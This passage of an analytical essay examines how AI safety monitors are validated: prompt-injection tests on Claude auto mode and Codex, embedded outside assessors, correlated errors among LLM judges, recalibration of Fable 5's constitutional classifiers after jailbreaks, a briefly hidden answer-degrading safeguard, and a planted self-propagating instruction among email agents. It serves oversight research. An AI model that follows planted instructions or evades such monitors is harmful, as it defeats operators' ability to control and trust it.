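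Anthropic didn't say how many attacks Apollo used, so outsiders can't calculate an uncertainty interval. It also didn't give a false-block rate for the hardened classifier, so part of the improvement could come from a lower threshold.

The held-out attacks came from the same testers as the shared ones and probably resembled them, so the retest is weaker evidence about attackers with other methods. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic.

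A held-out set is useful only for a short time. Once the developer learns which cases failed, it can tune the monitor on them. A developer that sees only an overall score can still tune to the set if it can submit many versions and keep the best one. Apollo plans to repeat its campaigns when developers release new monitors or when models become riskier, and each campaign will need new attacks.

The exercise did fairly well by the standard of effective challenge. Apollo reported its recommendations before the launch and says that Anthropic implemented them. However, Apollo's account contains no figures, and all the published ones come from Anthropic.

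### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also hired another outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs built 72 scenarios in which an agent reads content containing planted instructions, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as a data leak or financial fraud. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

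By the rule of three, no successes in 720 independent attempts would put a 95% upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate. But ten runs of one scenario use the same planted text, so they may well all end the same way. If they always do, the test has only 72 independent trials and the bound is 4.1%. Between these extremes, the number of independent trials is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{720}{1 + 9\rho}$$

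where $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 131 trials and a bound of 2.3%.

When every attack fails, the results can't show how large the correlation is between attempts at the same scenario, but the results for OpenAI's Codex could. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, which corresponds to 42 of 720 attempts. Repeating a scenario adds almost no information if those 42 successes came from five scenarios, the fewest possible, but much more if they came from 42 different ones. Anthropic published success rates for text and browser tasks but no breakdown by scenario, so 4% is the safer bound until it publishes one.

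A bigger problem is that the test is weak evidence about the monitor, because the attacks rarely succeeded without it. Trajectory Labs also ran Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, and the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, compared with none with auto mode. Even if auto mode made no difference, two successes spread at random over both sets of runs would both fall in the unmonitored set a quarter of the time.

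So the test is good evidence that the newest Claude models resist these attacks, but it provides almost no evidence about what auto mode adds, because the monitor had hardly anything to catch. Anthropic also recommends treating the results as a measurement of the underlying model, but its reason is that Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools instead of the companies' extensions, which have built-in safeguards.

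Oddly, the same test says more about Codex's monitor, because OpenAI's model followed the planted instructions often enough. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review seems to have prevented about 70% of them. (OpenAI released a new version of it shortly before Anthropic published the results.)

A better test of auto mode would ensure that the agent attempts something harmful. Testers could insert the harmful action, as Apollo did, or run the classifier with an older model that still obeys planted instructions. They would also need attackers who study the whole product. Trajectory Labs' attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the test, so they weren't adapted to the newer models or to auto mode. Later that month, according to Willison (2026), the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a successful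 attack on auto mode in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

### Assessors who work inside the company

Apollo and Trajectory Labs each ran a single short test. In the autumn of 2026, AI developers began hosting outside assessors for longer periods. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared these assessors to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He wanted them to verify that a company follows its safety practices, which would presumably include its use of monitors.

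Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff work with Anthropic's equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

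A developer can redact much of the evidence in an outside tester's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, though it concerns the speed of AI research and not monitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted information, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under similar terms, testers of a monitor could report that its miss rate is too high but might have to leave out the tests that show it. Some redaction would be reasonable, since a full description of a successful attack helps attackers. Publishing the number of attacks and the miss rate usually doesn't help them, and outside readers need both.

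OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

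| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Work related to monitors | Checking that the company follows its safety practices | Whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working against it | None directly; it reviews OpenAI's tests of model behaviour |
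| Publication | Its risk assessments, with no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Means of getting a change | Published findings | Published findings | Published findings and an unredacted report to a board committee |

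METR's work at OpenAI is the most relevant to monitors. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the monitors may have missed, and it can read the monitors' records for that run. Comparing those records with what METR finds independently is a way to estimate the monitors' miss rate. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second stress test of OpenAI's monitoring. Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe the first in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. It lasted three weeks, and they could read the monitor's code and prompts and interview its engineers.

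OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use. The monitors therefore watch the company's own agents, and customers who rely on Codex's approval classifier shouldn't expect to learn its miss rate. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal from Apollo's side, has a similar limit. It suggests that assessors test claims such as that monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. It deliberately leaves out interventions that block actions. Coverage is a good place to start, given what happened at TD Bank, but customers wouldn't learn from any of this how often a gate blocks legitimate work.

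Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This could matter a great deal for coverage. If an engineer mentions that some agents bypass the monitor, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence from the logs or code before reporting the gap. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects against publishing a misunderstanding, but it also makes informal knowledge harder to use, and the reasons for a gap in coverage may not be written down anywhere.

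OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a monitor because attackers could exploit an unrepaired fault, but it should have a fixed end date because users keep relying on the monitor in the meantime.

### Access without authority

Critics, including AI safety researchers cited in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), say this is much less than the companies promised. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged.

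Full access would not settle the matter either. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The article predates the October terms, which answer part of the objection by denying Anthropic a veto over what METR publishes. But the point about authority still seems right. The OCC could cap TD Bank's growth until the bank repaired its monitoring, whereas METR can publish criticism but can't force Anthropic to respond.

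Authority isn't enough by itself, since the OCC had plenty of it and still failed to follow up the warnings in JPMorgan's routine reports. It isn't always necessary either, since Anthropic changed its classifier after Apollo's test without any known obligation to do so. But that decision was easy because the change improved a product the company was about to promote. Acting on a finding would be harder if it delayed a launch or made a popular product more annoying to use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

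A developer could give testers' findings more weight by committing to a response before the test. For example, it could announce that if the miss rate on an assessor's held-out set exceeds 10%, the riskiest actions will require human approval until a retest. Basel's backtesting zones also set responses in advance. With such a commitment, the tester would not have to persuade a product team facing a launch date. The developer could still break its promise, but others would know.

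*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for escalating disagreements. It lists monitoring of internal agents as one of three areas to cover first. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's lasts six weeks, so a monitor could change soon after the assessors leave. Transluce expects to return for a broader assessment in early 2027.

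### Whether one AI model can check another

Six people can't label many thousands of actions, so testers increasingly use language models to help. Anthropic used one to grade flagged sessions, and Ji and colleagues used Claude Opus to label actions that a Claude agent had taken and a Claude classifier had judged. A model works quickly and has no career at stake, but it may lack independence if it makes the same mistakes as the monitor.

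*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four choices, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so buying the validator from a competitor is only a partial solution.

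Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that each answer 90% of four-choice questions correctly will agree about 81% of the time even if their errors are unrelated, simply because both are usually right. Their measure therefore has the form

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

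If those two models agreed 90% of the time, their similarity would be about 0.46. The full version of the measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Correlated errors make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a monitor misses 20 of 100 harmful actions, and an operator estimates its miss rate using labels from a second model, which also misses 20 of the 100. For simplicity, assume that neither model flags acceptable actions.

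| Correlation between the two models' misses | Monitor's misses that the second model recognises | Monitor's catches that the second model recognises | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 8 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0% |

If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second model's labels give the correct miss rate, even though that model is no better than the monitor. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the labels give half the true miss rate. More labels from the same model won't correct this, but human labels on a random sample might, particularly if the sample includes actions that both models accepted.

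Both 2025 studies relied largely on questions with known answers, and the correlation may be different for verdicts on an agent's commands. It can also be lower if the second model has better information. When Apollo Research inserts a failure into a session, its labelling system has information about what to look for and can use far more computing time than a deployed monitor could. Even a copy of the monitor might label such cases well. An executable answer key, like the one Yang and colleagues used, removes the need for a second model's judgment on the rules it covers.

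Labelling is only part of validation, and banks are considering AI agents for the rest, such as reading a developer's evidence and drafting findings. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, argues that such agents can easily get credit for work that ordinary software did. The paper proposes starting with a fixed set of automatic tests that involve no language model, then crediting an agent with detection only if it finds a fault those tests don't report.

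The paper illustrates the problem with six versions of an invented credit-scoring model that contain five faults in total. The fixed tests report three of them. One of the other two is a developer's note that calls the model's calibration acceptable, although the model predicted 20 defaults in one group of borrowers and 45 occurred. Ahmadi Achachlouei scored five simple scripts instead of real agents, one of which gives ideal answers. Of the four flawed scripts, one repeats the fixed tests' results, one always requests more evidence, one reports harmless differences as faults, and one accepts whatever the developer wrote.

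The four flawed scripts tied on ordinary measures. Each got four of the six cases right and found three of the five faults, all of which the fixed tests had already reported. The new scoring gave them no credit for detection and separated them by their other mistakes. The script that always asked for more evidence took 12 unnecessary actions, and the trusting one endorsed all three of the developer's false statements.

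When an agent finds a fault that a fixed test could have caught, validators add that test for the next round. Ahmadi Achachlouei did this with the calibration fault. The score of the script that only repeats test results then rose from four correct cases to five, though nobody had improved the script. An operator could use the same method with an AI tester that invents attacks on a monitor. The operator would add each successful attack to the fixed tests and then give the tester further credit only for new attacks.

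The scoring system needed several repairs. Earlier versions passed all their own checks, 62 out of 62 in one case, but had faults that made the results misleading. In one version, the scoring model under test reused code from the reference meant to check it, so both would have made the same errors. This is a simple case of the problem of correlated models, which can occur without any AI.

No language-model agent has gone through the comparison yet, so it is unknown whether one would help. The paper proposes a pilot with 12 independently written families of cases, two versions of each, and two human validators who score every answer without knowing which method produced it. The two versions of a case don't count as separate evidence, for the same reason that Trajectory Labs' repeated runs don't. Even if an agent made no serious error in any of the 12 families, its true failure rate could still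 be as high as 22%.

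## Recalibrating the Fable 5 safety classifiers

When testers or users find faults in a monitor, its developer usually has to recalibrate it by moving its threshold or retraining it. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic publicly did this several times to the classifiers that decide which questions its Fable models may answer. Most of the announcements gave a figure for one kind of error and described the other only in words.

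### How a written constitution becomes a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original design, which starts with a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers in each category. Software then translates and rewords them, and disguises some as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers train the classifiers on the results and on harmless requests collected from contractors.

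The permitted list is essential because a classifier trained without it tends to block harmless requests too. Anthropic can therefore recalibrate by rewriting the constitution and retraining, as well as by moving the threshold. Rewriting the constitution can reduce both misses and false blocks, but it also changes what counts as an error.

The first prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. For the next version, which covered chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false blocks on public sets of requests under fixed caps of 0.5% to 5%. This version stopped over 95% of a large set of generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional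 Classifiers* (2025) reports that this increase was not statistically significant. It also reports that one participant in a week-long public trial found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all eight forbidden questions.

### From 0.38% to 0.05%

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this design with a cascade. An activation probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a fine-tuned language model. The final score combines the two:

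$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Out of a million queries, the probe escalates about 55,000 and the system refuses about 500. The probe can raise many false alarms because escalation only sends a query to the second stage, but an attack that the probe scores as safe never reaches that stage. Combining the probe's score with the language model's helps because their errors are less similar than those of two language models. The system increases compute by about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

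Cunningham and colleagues ran the cascade for a month in shadow mode, in which it scored live traffic without blocking anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% fall, from 0.38%, in refusals of harmless queries.

That comparison is misleading. The 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged, including any harmful ones, while the 0.38% is an increase in refusals over an unguarded model, measured on whole conversations. The older sample of 5,000 conversations was also too small to measure a rate as low as 0.05%, which would produce only two or three flags. The paper's own version of the previous generation is a better baseline. It flagged 0.073%, so refusals fell by about a third. An intermediate version flagged only 0.036%, slightly less than the final system.

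The evidence on misses is weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. If attempts were independent and the final system were no better than the previous generation, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. They found five in 569,000 attempts on the intermediate version, and the difference between that rate and the final system's could easily be due to chance.

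### A launch with a deliberately wide margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request falls back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. A user whose request is wrongly flagged therefore still gets an answer, but a weaker one. Developers who call the model directly get a refusal by default, with a code for the category.

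Anthropic set these classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. For biology, the margin covered nearly the whole subject, including questions about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

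According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This rate isn't directly comparable to 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If each query independently has a 0.05% chance of being flagged, a session of 100 queries has a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. The session figure therefore doesn't show how wide the margin was, and it doesn't separate mistaken fallbacks from correct ones.

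Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 has more evidence about misses. The cybersecurity classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs of a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit software flaws. But the runs covered only 41 flaws, and nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. The flag also came after 27 turns on average, so the classifiers let a good deal of work through first. An automated attacker that could rewind after each block got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

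People had somewhat more success getting past the safeguards than the automated tests might suggest. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute got answers to single harmful questions in only a few hours, though they had not yet completed long tasks reliably. A public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two narrow jailbreaks. However, its participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and they could not automate their attacks or rewind conversations.

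The card reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of a set of sensitive but harmless requests, a figure that could easily mislead a buyer about false blocks. A fallback presumably didn't count as a refusal if Opus 4.8 answered the question, so this rate can stay near zero however wide the margin is. An operator that uses fallbacks needs to count them separately.

### Hidden interventions and the loss of complaints

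Fable 5 also launched with a different kind of safeguard, meant to stop it from helping other companies build frontier language models. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activations. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

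AI researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguards visible. By June 11 the card described an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

Much of the criticism was about honesty and competition, but the hidden version also made the classifier harder to validate. If a classifier wrongly flags a request and shows a notice, the user can complain, and the developer can look up the request and label it. If the model instead gives a worse answer without saying so, the user will probably conclude that the model is poor at the task or that the question was badly worded. Any complaint will be about the quality of the answer and won't point the developer to the classifier. The developer might therefore receive no reports of wrongly flagged requests, whether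 the classifier was wrong 1% or 90% of the time.

The small share of traffic makes this worse. An effect on 0.03% of requests would barely change an average over all users, but it could be large for a few organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. They probably sent much more than average, so the real share would be lower. Researchers comparing models on such tasks would also have measured the intervention without knowing it.

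Developers have a reasonable case for hiding interventions, because an attacker who sees a block knows to try something else. Anthropic's automated attacker relied on that feedback. But a developer that does so needs to replace the complaints with another source of outside evidence about false blocks. For example, independent reviewers could label a random sample of the flagged requests.

### What complaints can and can't measure

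Visible fallbacks let users complain about wrongful blocks, but the complaints are a biased sample of those errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 health questions and 100 research requests from professional biologists. If 1% of the blocked health questions and 20% of the blocked research requests lead to complaints, the developer receives 10 complaints about health and 20 about research. A developer relying on complaints would conclude that research is the bigger problem, although it accounts for a tenth as many errors. A good fallback model also reduces complaints, since users who get an adequate answer have little reason to complain.

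Complaints are therefore better for finding kinds of error than for estimating how often each occurs. After a cluster of complaints about lab results, for example, a validator could sample blocked requests on that topic and measure how many were harmless. Anthropic can take these samples because it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives.

Some complaints aren't about classifier errors. A biologist whose virology question is sent to a weaker model may be harmless, but the constitution restricts virology, so the classifier did what its developers intended. Retraining the classifier to treat this as a mistake would undermine the rule. The people responsible for the risk should decide whether the rule is too broad and, if it is, change the constitution.

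Users almost never complain about a classifier's misses, so a developer has to pay people to look for them. An outside report had already shown how much one miss could matter by June 30, when Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

### The suspension and the July classifier

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier.

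Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but it didn't publish the size of the increase. For a coding model, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of requests would be a minor nuisance, but a rise to 5% would be a serious defect.

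The 99% figure is also narrow because it measures a behaviour that Anthropic trained the classifier to block. A high score is therefore expected, as with the attacks that Apollo Research shared before retesting auto mode. A validator would want to know the miss rate on techniques not used in training and the number of cases behind the 99%. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong, but it published no figures from those tests.

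The old classifier may not have made a serious mistake. Anthropic found that several weaker models could produce the results Fable 5 produced in the report, and it regards the reported behaviour as routine defensive work that fell inside the safety margin. If so, the classifier should have stopped the bypass under the company's blocking rules, but its failure did little harm, and the July change both repaired a fault and widened the protected area. Some of the newly blocked coding requests would then be the intended result of a stricter rule.

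JPMorgan's reviewers in 2012 had to judge a model that would loosen a limit, and Anthropic faced the opposite pressure. With its best product offline, the company had a strong reason to accept more false blocks if that would satisfy the government. Accepting them may have been the right decision, but a monitor retrained in two weeks in response to one report needs a full retest, including on ordinary traffic.

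### The August biology update

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the biology margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could then answer most everyday health questions and more clinical ones, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

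The announcement gives no miss rate and reports only that Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The system cards don't give a miss rate either. The June card and the September card for the next model, Fable 5.1, both have sections on testing the cybersecurity safeguards, but neither has one for the biology classifiers. Their biology sections mostly measure what the model can do without the classifiers.

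An 85% fall in fallbacks does not show how the number of missed dangerous requests changed. Suppose the old classifier redirected 10,000 biology requests, 100 of which were dangerous, and the new one redirects 1,500. The new classifier might still catch all 100, or it might release 85 of them. If reviewers read 300 of the 8,500 released requests and found nothing dangerous, they still could not rule out the second case, because by the rule of three as many as 85 of the released requests might be dangerous. They would have to read about 2,550 and find nothing dangerous to lower that limit to 10.

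It would be much cheaper to have experts write several hundred dangerous requests, keep the requests from the developers, and run both classifiers on them. Anthropic may well have done something like this, but the announcement gives no such results.

Part of the 85% fall also came from new rules about what to allow, and part may have come from a classifier that follows its rules more accurately. A validator could separate the two by having reviewers label the same sample of requests under both the old and the new constitution. If the old classifier mostly followed the old rules, its false blocks were a policy choice, and the August figure is weak evidence that the new classifier is more accurate.

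### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which was released on September 1, reports more about both kinds of error. The cybersecurity classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful requests, meaning that the test is now too easy to reveal any weakness. In a harder test with an automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Its classifiers blocked more purely defensive coding sessions than Opus 5's but fewer than Fable 5's, partly because a policy change lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. It still may not look for them in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to search.

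The data behind these results have limits. Anthropic took the defensive sessions from users of two older Opus models and used a language model to classify them as defensive. For its tests on finding vulnerabilities, it used its own monitoring probes to sample traffic. The sample would therefore exclude requests that the probes missed, and the deployed system is most likely to miss those same requests because it also begins with a probe.

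A second detector can help find such misses. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each of its own conversations after responding. On Fable 5, these self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June, the method has also found large-scale misuse that other methods had not. The 78% measures agreement with another model, so it isn't a detection rate for all misuse. The new cases are more useful to a validator because reviewers can check whether the blocking classifiers should have stopped them.

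Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that in November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic described its safeguards as just as strong as the previous model's. The 55% figure can't be combined with the 85% from August, which covers biology fallbacks on Fable 5, an earlier model.

| Change | Evidence on false blocks | Evidence on misses | What a validator would ask for next |
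|---|---|---|---|
| June 9: Fable 5 | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | 407 of 410 benchmark runs flagged; automated attacker completed 5% of tasks | The share of fallbacks that were mistaken |
| July 1: retrained cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding flagged | One technique blocked in over 99% of cases | The size of the increase, and results on unfamiliar techniques |
| August 7: new biology constitution | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Classifier still "generally" triggers | Old and new miss rates on the same dangerous requests |
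| September 1: Fable 5.1 | Fewer defensive sessions blocked than on Fable 5 | Saturated test; similar robustness to Fable 5 | A harder test, with cases not selected by a probe |
| November: Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer requests blocked in early tests | Safeguards described as equally strong | The attacks and results behind that description |

### What should end a wide margin

Fable 5's margin worked like a bank's overlay on a deficient model. Anthropic knew its classifiers couldn't yet separate harmless biology from dangerous biology, so it blocked nearly all biology. This is a sensible use of an overlay, and better than relying on classifiers that weren't ready.

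A bank's backtesting multiplier depends on its model's record, and it falls again once enough exceptions drop out of the twelve-month count. Anthropic promised to narrow its safeguards as soon as possible, but it gave no calculation of how wide they had to be and no test for when it could narrow them. The biology margin lasted 59 days before the August update, and outsiders can't tell whether that was too long or too short.

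A developer should decide whether to narrow a safety margin based on how many attacks the classifier misses. A fall in complaints or fallbacks shows that users are happier, which is the reason to narrow the margin, but any loosening would produce the same fall. Before launch, the developer could commit to narrowing the margin once a new classifier misses no more attacks on a held-out set than the current one does with its wide margin. It could also publish the false-block rate it hopes to reach, so that users know what they are waiting for.

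A review date is useful too, given how long TD Bank's temporarily disabled scenarios stayed off. On that date, somebody outside the product team should have to decide whether to renew the margin, using an updated estimate of how many harmless requests it blocks. The margin should not expire automatically, because if the better classifier is late, that would leave a dangerous model with a weak gate.

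Anthropic said it kept a wide cybersecurity margin on Fable 5.1 because it wanted time to improve the classifiers and because the model was more able to do harm. A better classifier can remove only the first reason. If each miss becomes twice as harmful, the miss rate has to halve to keep the expected harm the same, so part of the margin may be permanent. The developer should treat that part as the monitor's normal threshold, report its false-block rate as a continuing drawback, and offer legitimate users another means of access. Anthropic has begun to offer this through programmes that verify biologists and security professionals and give them looser safeguards.

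## Why a threshold set on old traffic fails on new traffic

Anthropic changed its Fable 5 classifiers on purpose, but a monitor's error rates can also change when nobody has changed the monitor. Operators choose a threshold using traffic they have already seen, and users then bring new tasks, tools and ways of writing. Several experiments published in 2026 measured this effect, and in some the false-block rate rose to several times its target.

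### Setting a threshold from harmless examples

An operator that can tolerate a false-block rate of 1% can choose a threshold without any examples of attacks. It can run the monitor on 1,000 harmless cases and pick a threshold that ten of them exceed. This threshold will be slightly too low because the operator fitted it to those particular cases, so on average about 1.1% of new harmless cases will exceed it.

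Conformal calibration removes this small bias:

1. Freeze the monitor, including its instructions, so that its scores can't change.
2. Score $n$ harmless cases that the developers did not use to build or tune it.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. For a target false-block rate $\alpha$, take the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Block anything that scores higher.

With 1,000 cases and a 1% target, the position is 990.99, which rounds up to 991. Nine of the calibration cases score above the threshold, one fewer than with the simple method. The guarantee is then

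$$P(\text{a new harmless case scores above the threshold}) \le \alpha$$

The guarantee assumes that the old and new harmless cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10 in 1,001, just under 1%. Ties make a block less likely, so the guarantee still holds.

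This argument holds however the monitor works. The guarantee doesn't cover misses, so even a monitor that gave random scores would meet the target while catching only about 1% of attacks.

The guarantee on the false-block rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for any one set can be higher. A threshold meant to block at most 1% of harmless cases needs at least 99 harmless cases for calibration, and with exactly 99 there is a 14% chance that the true false-block rate is above 2%. With 1,000 cases, that chance falls to about 0.5%. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least 1,000.

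The overall false-block rate is an average across all harmless traffic, so it can hide a much higher rate for one group. If 3% of harmless requests come from security companies, a monitor that blocks 30% of those requests and 0.1% of the rest has an overall false-block rate of about 1%.

### New templates and new sources of email

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public detector for malicious instructions that spread from one agent to the next. DonkeyRail compares an email agent's reply with the records the agent retrieved, and flags close matches. Xiao planted a record asking the agent to add seven to a ticket number and pass the instructions on. Xiao counted an attack as successful if the next two agents both did the sum with new ticket numbers. The test also used harmless replies, including quotations and reused templates that the user had asked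 for.

Xiao set the threshold with the simple method, allowing at most three alerts on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. None of these replies triggered an alert, so at least four must have tied for the highest score, because the method puts the threshold just above the fourth-highest. On 192 new harmless replies per model, the same rule produced 15 false alerts (7.8%) for GPT-6 Luna and 69 (35.9%) for GPT-6.1 Sol.

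The new replies used different request templates and different record formats, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. In an earlier run, where the old and new replies shared templates, the calibrated threshold raised no false alerts. That fits the theory, although the two runs differed in other ways.

The higher threshold also cut the number of successful attacks on Luna that DonkeyRail caught, from 11 of 19 at its default setting to one after calibration. (Sol never followed the planted instructions, so there were no successful attacks on it to catch.) This failure has little to do with new traffic, because harmless quotations resemble their sources at least as closely as many successful attacks do, and no threshold can separate the two. At the default setting, DonkeyRail flagged all 30 of the quotations and reused templates that Luna had completed correctly.

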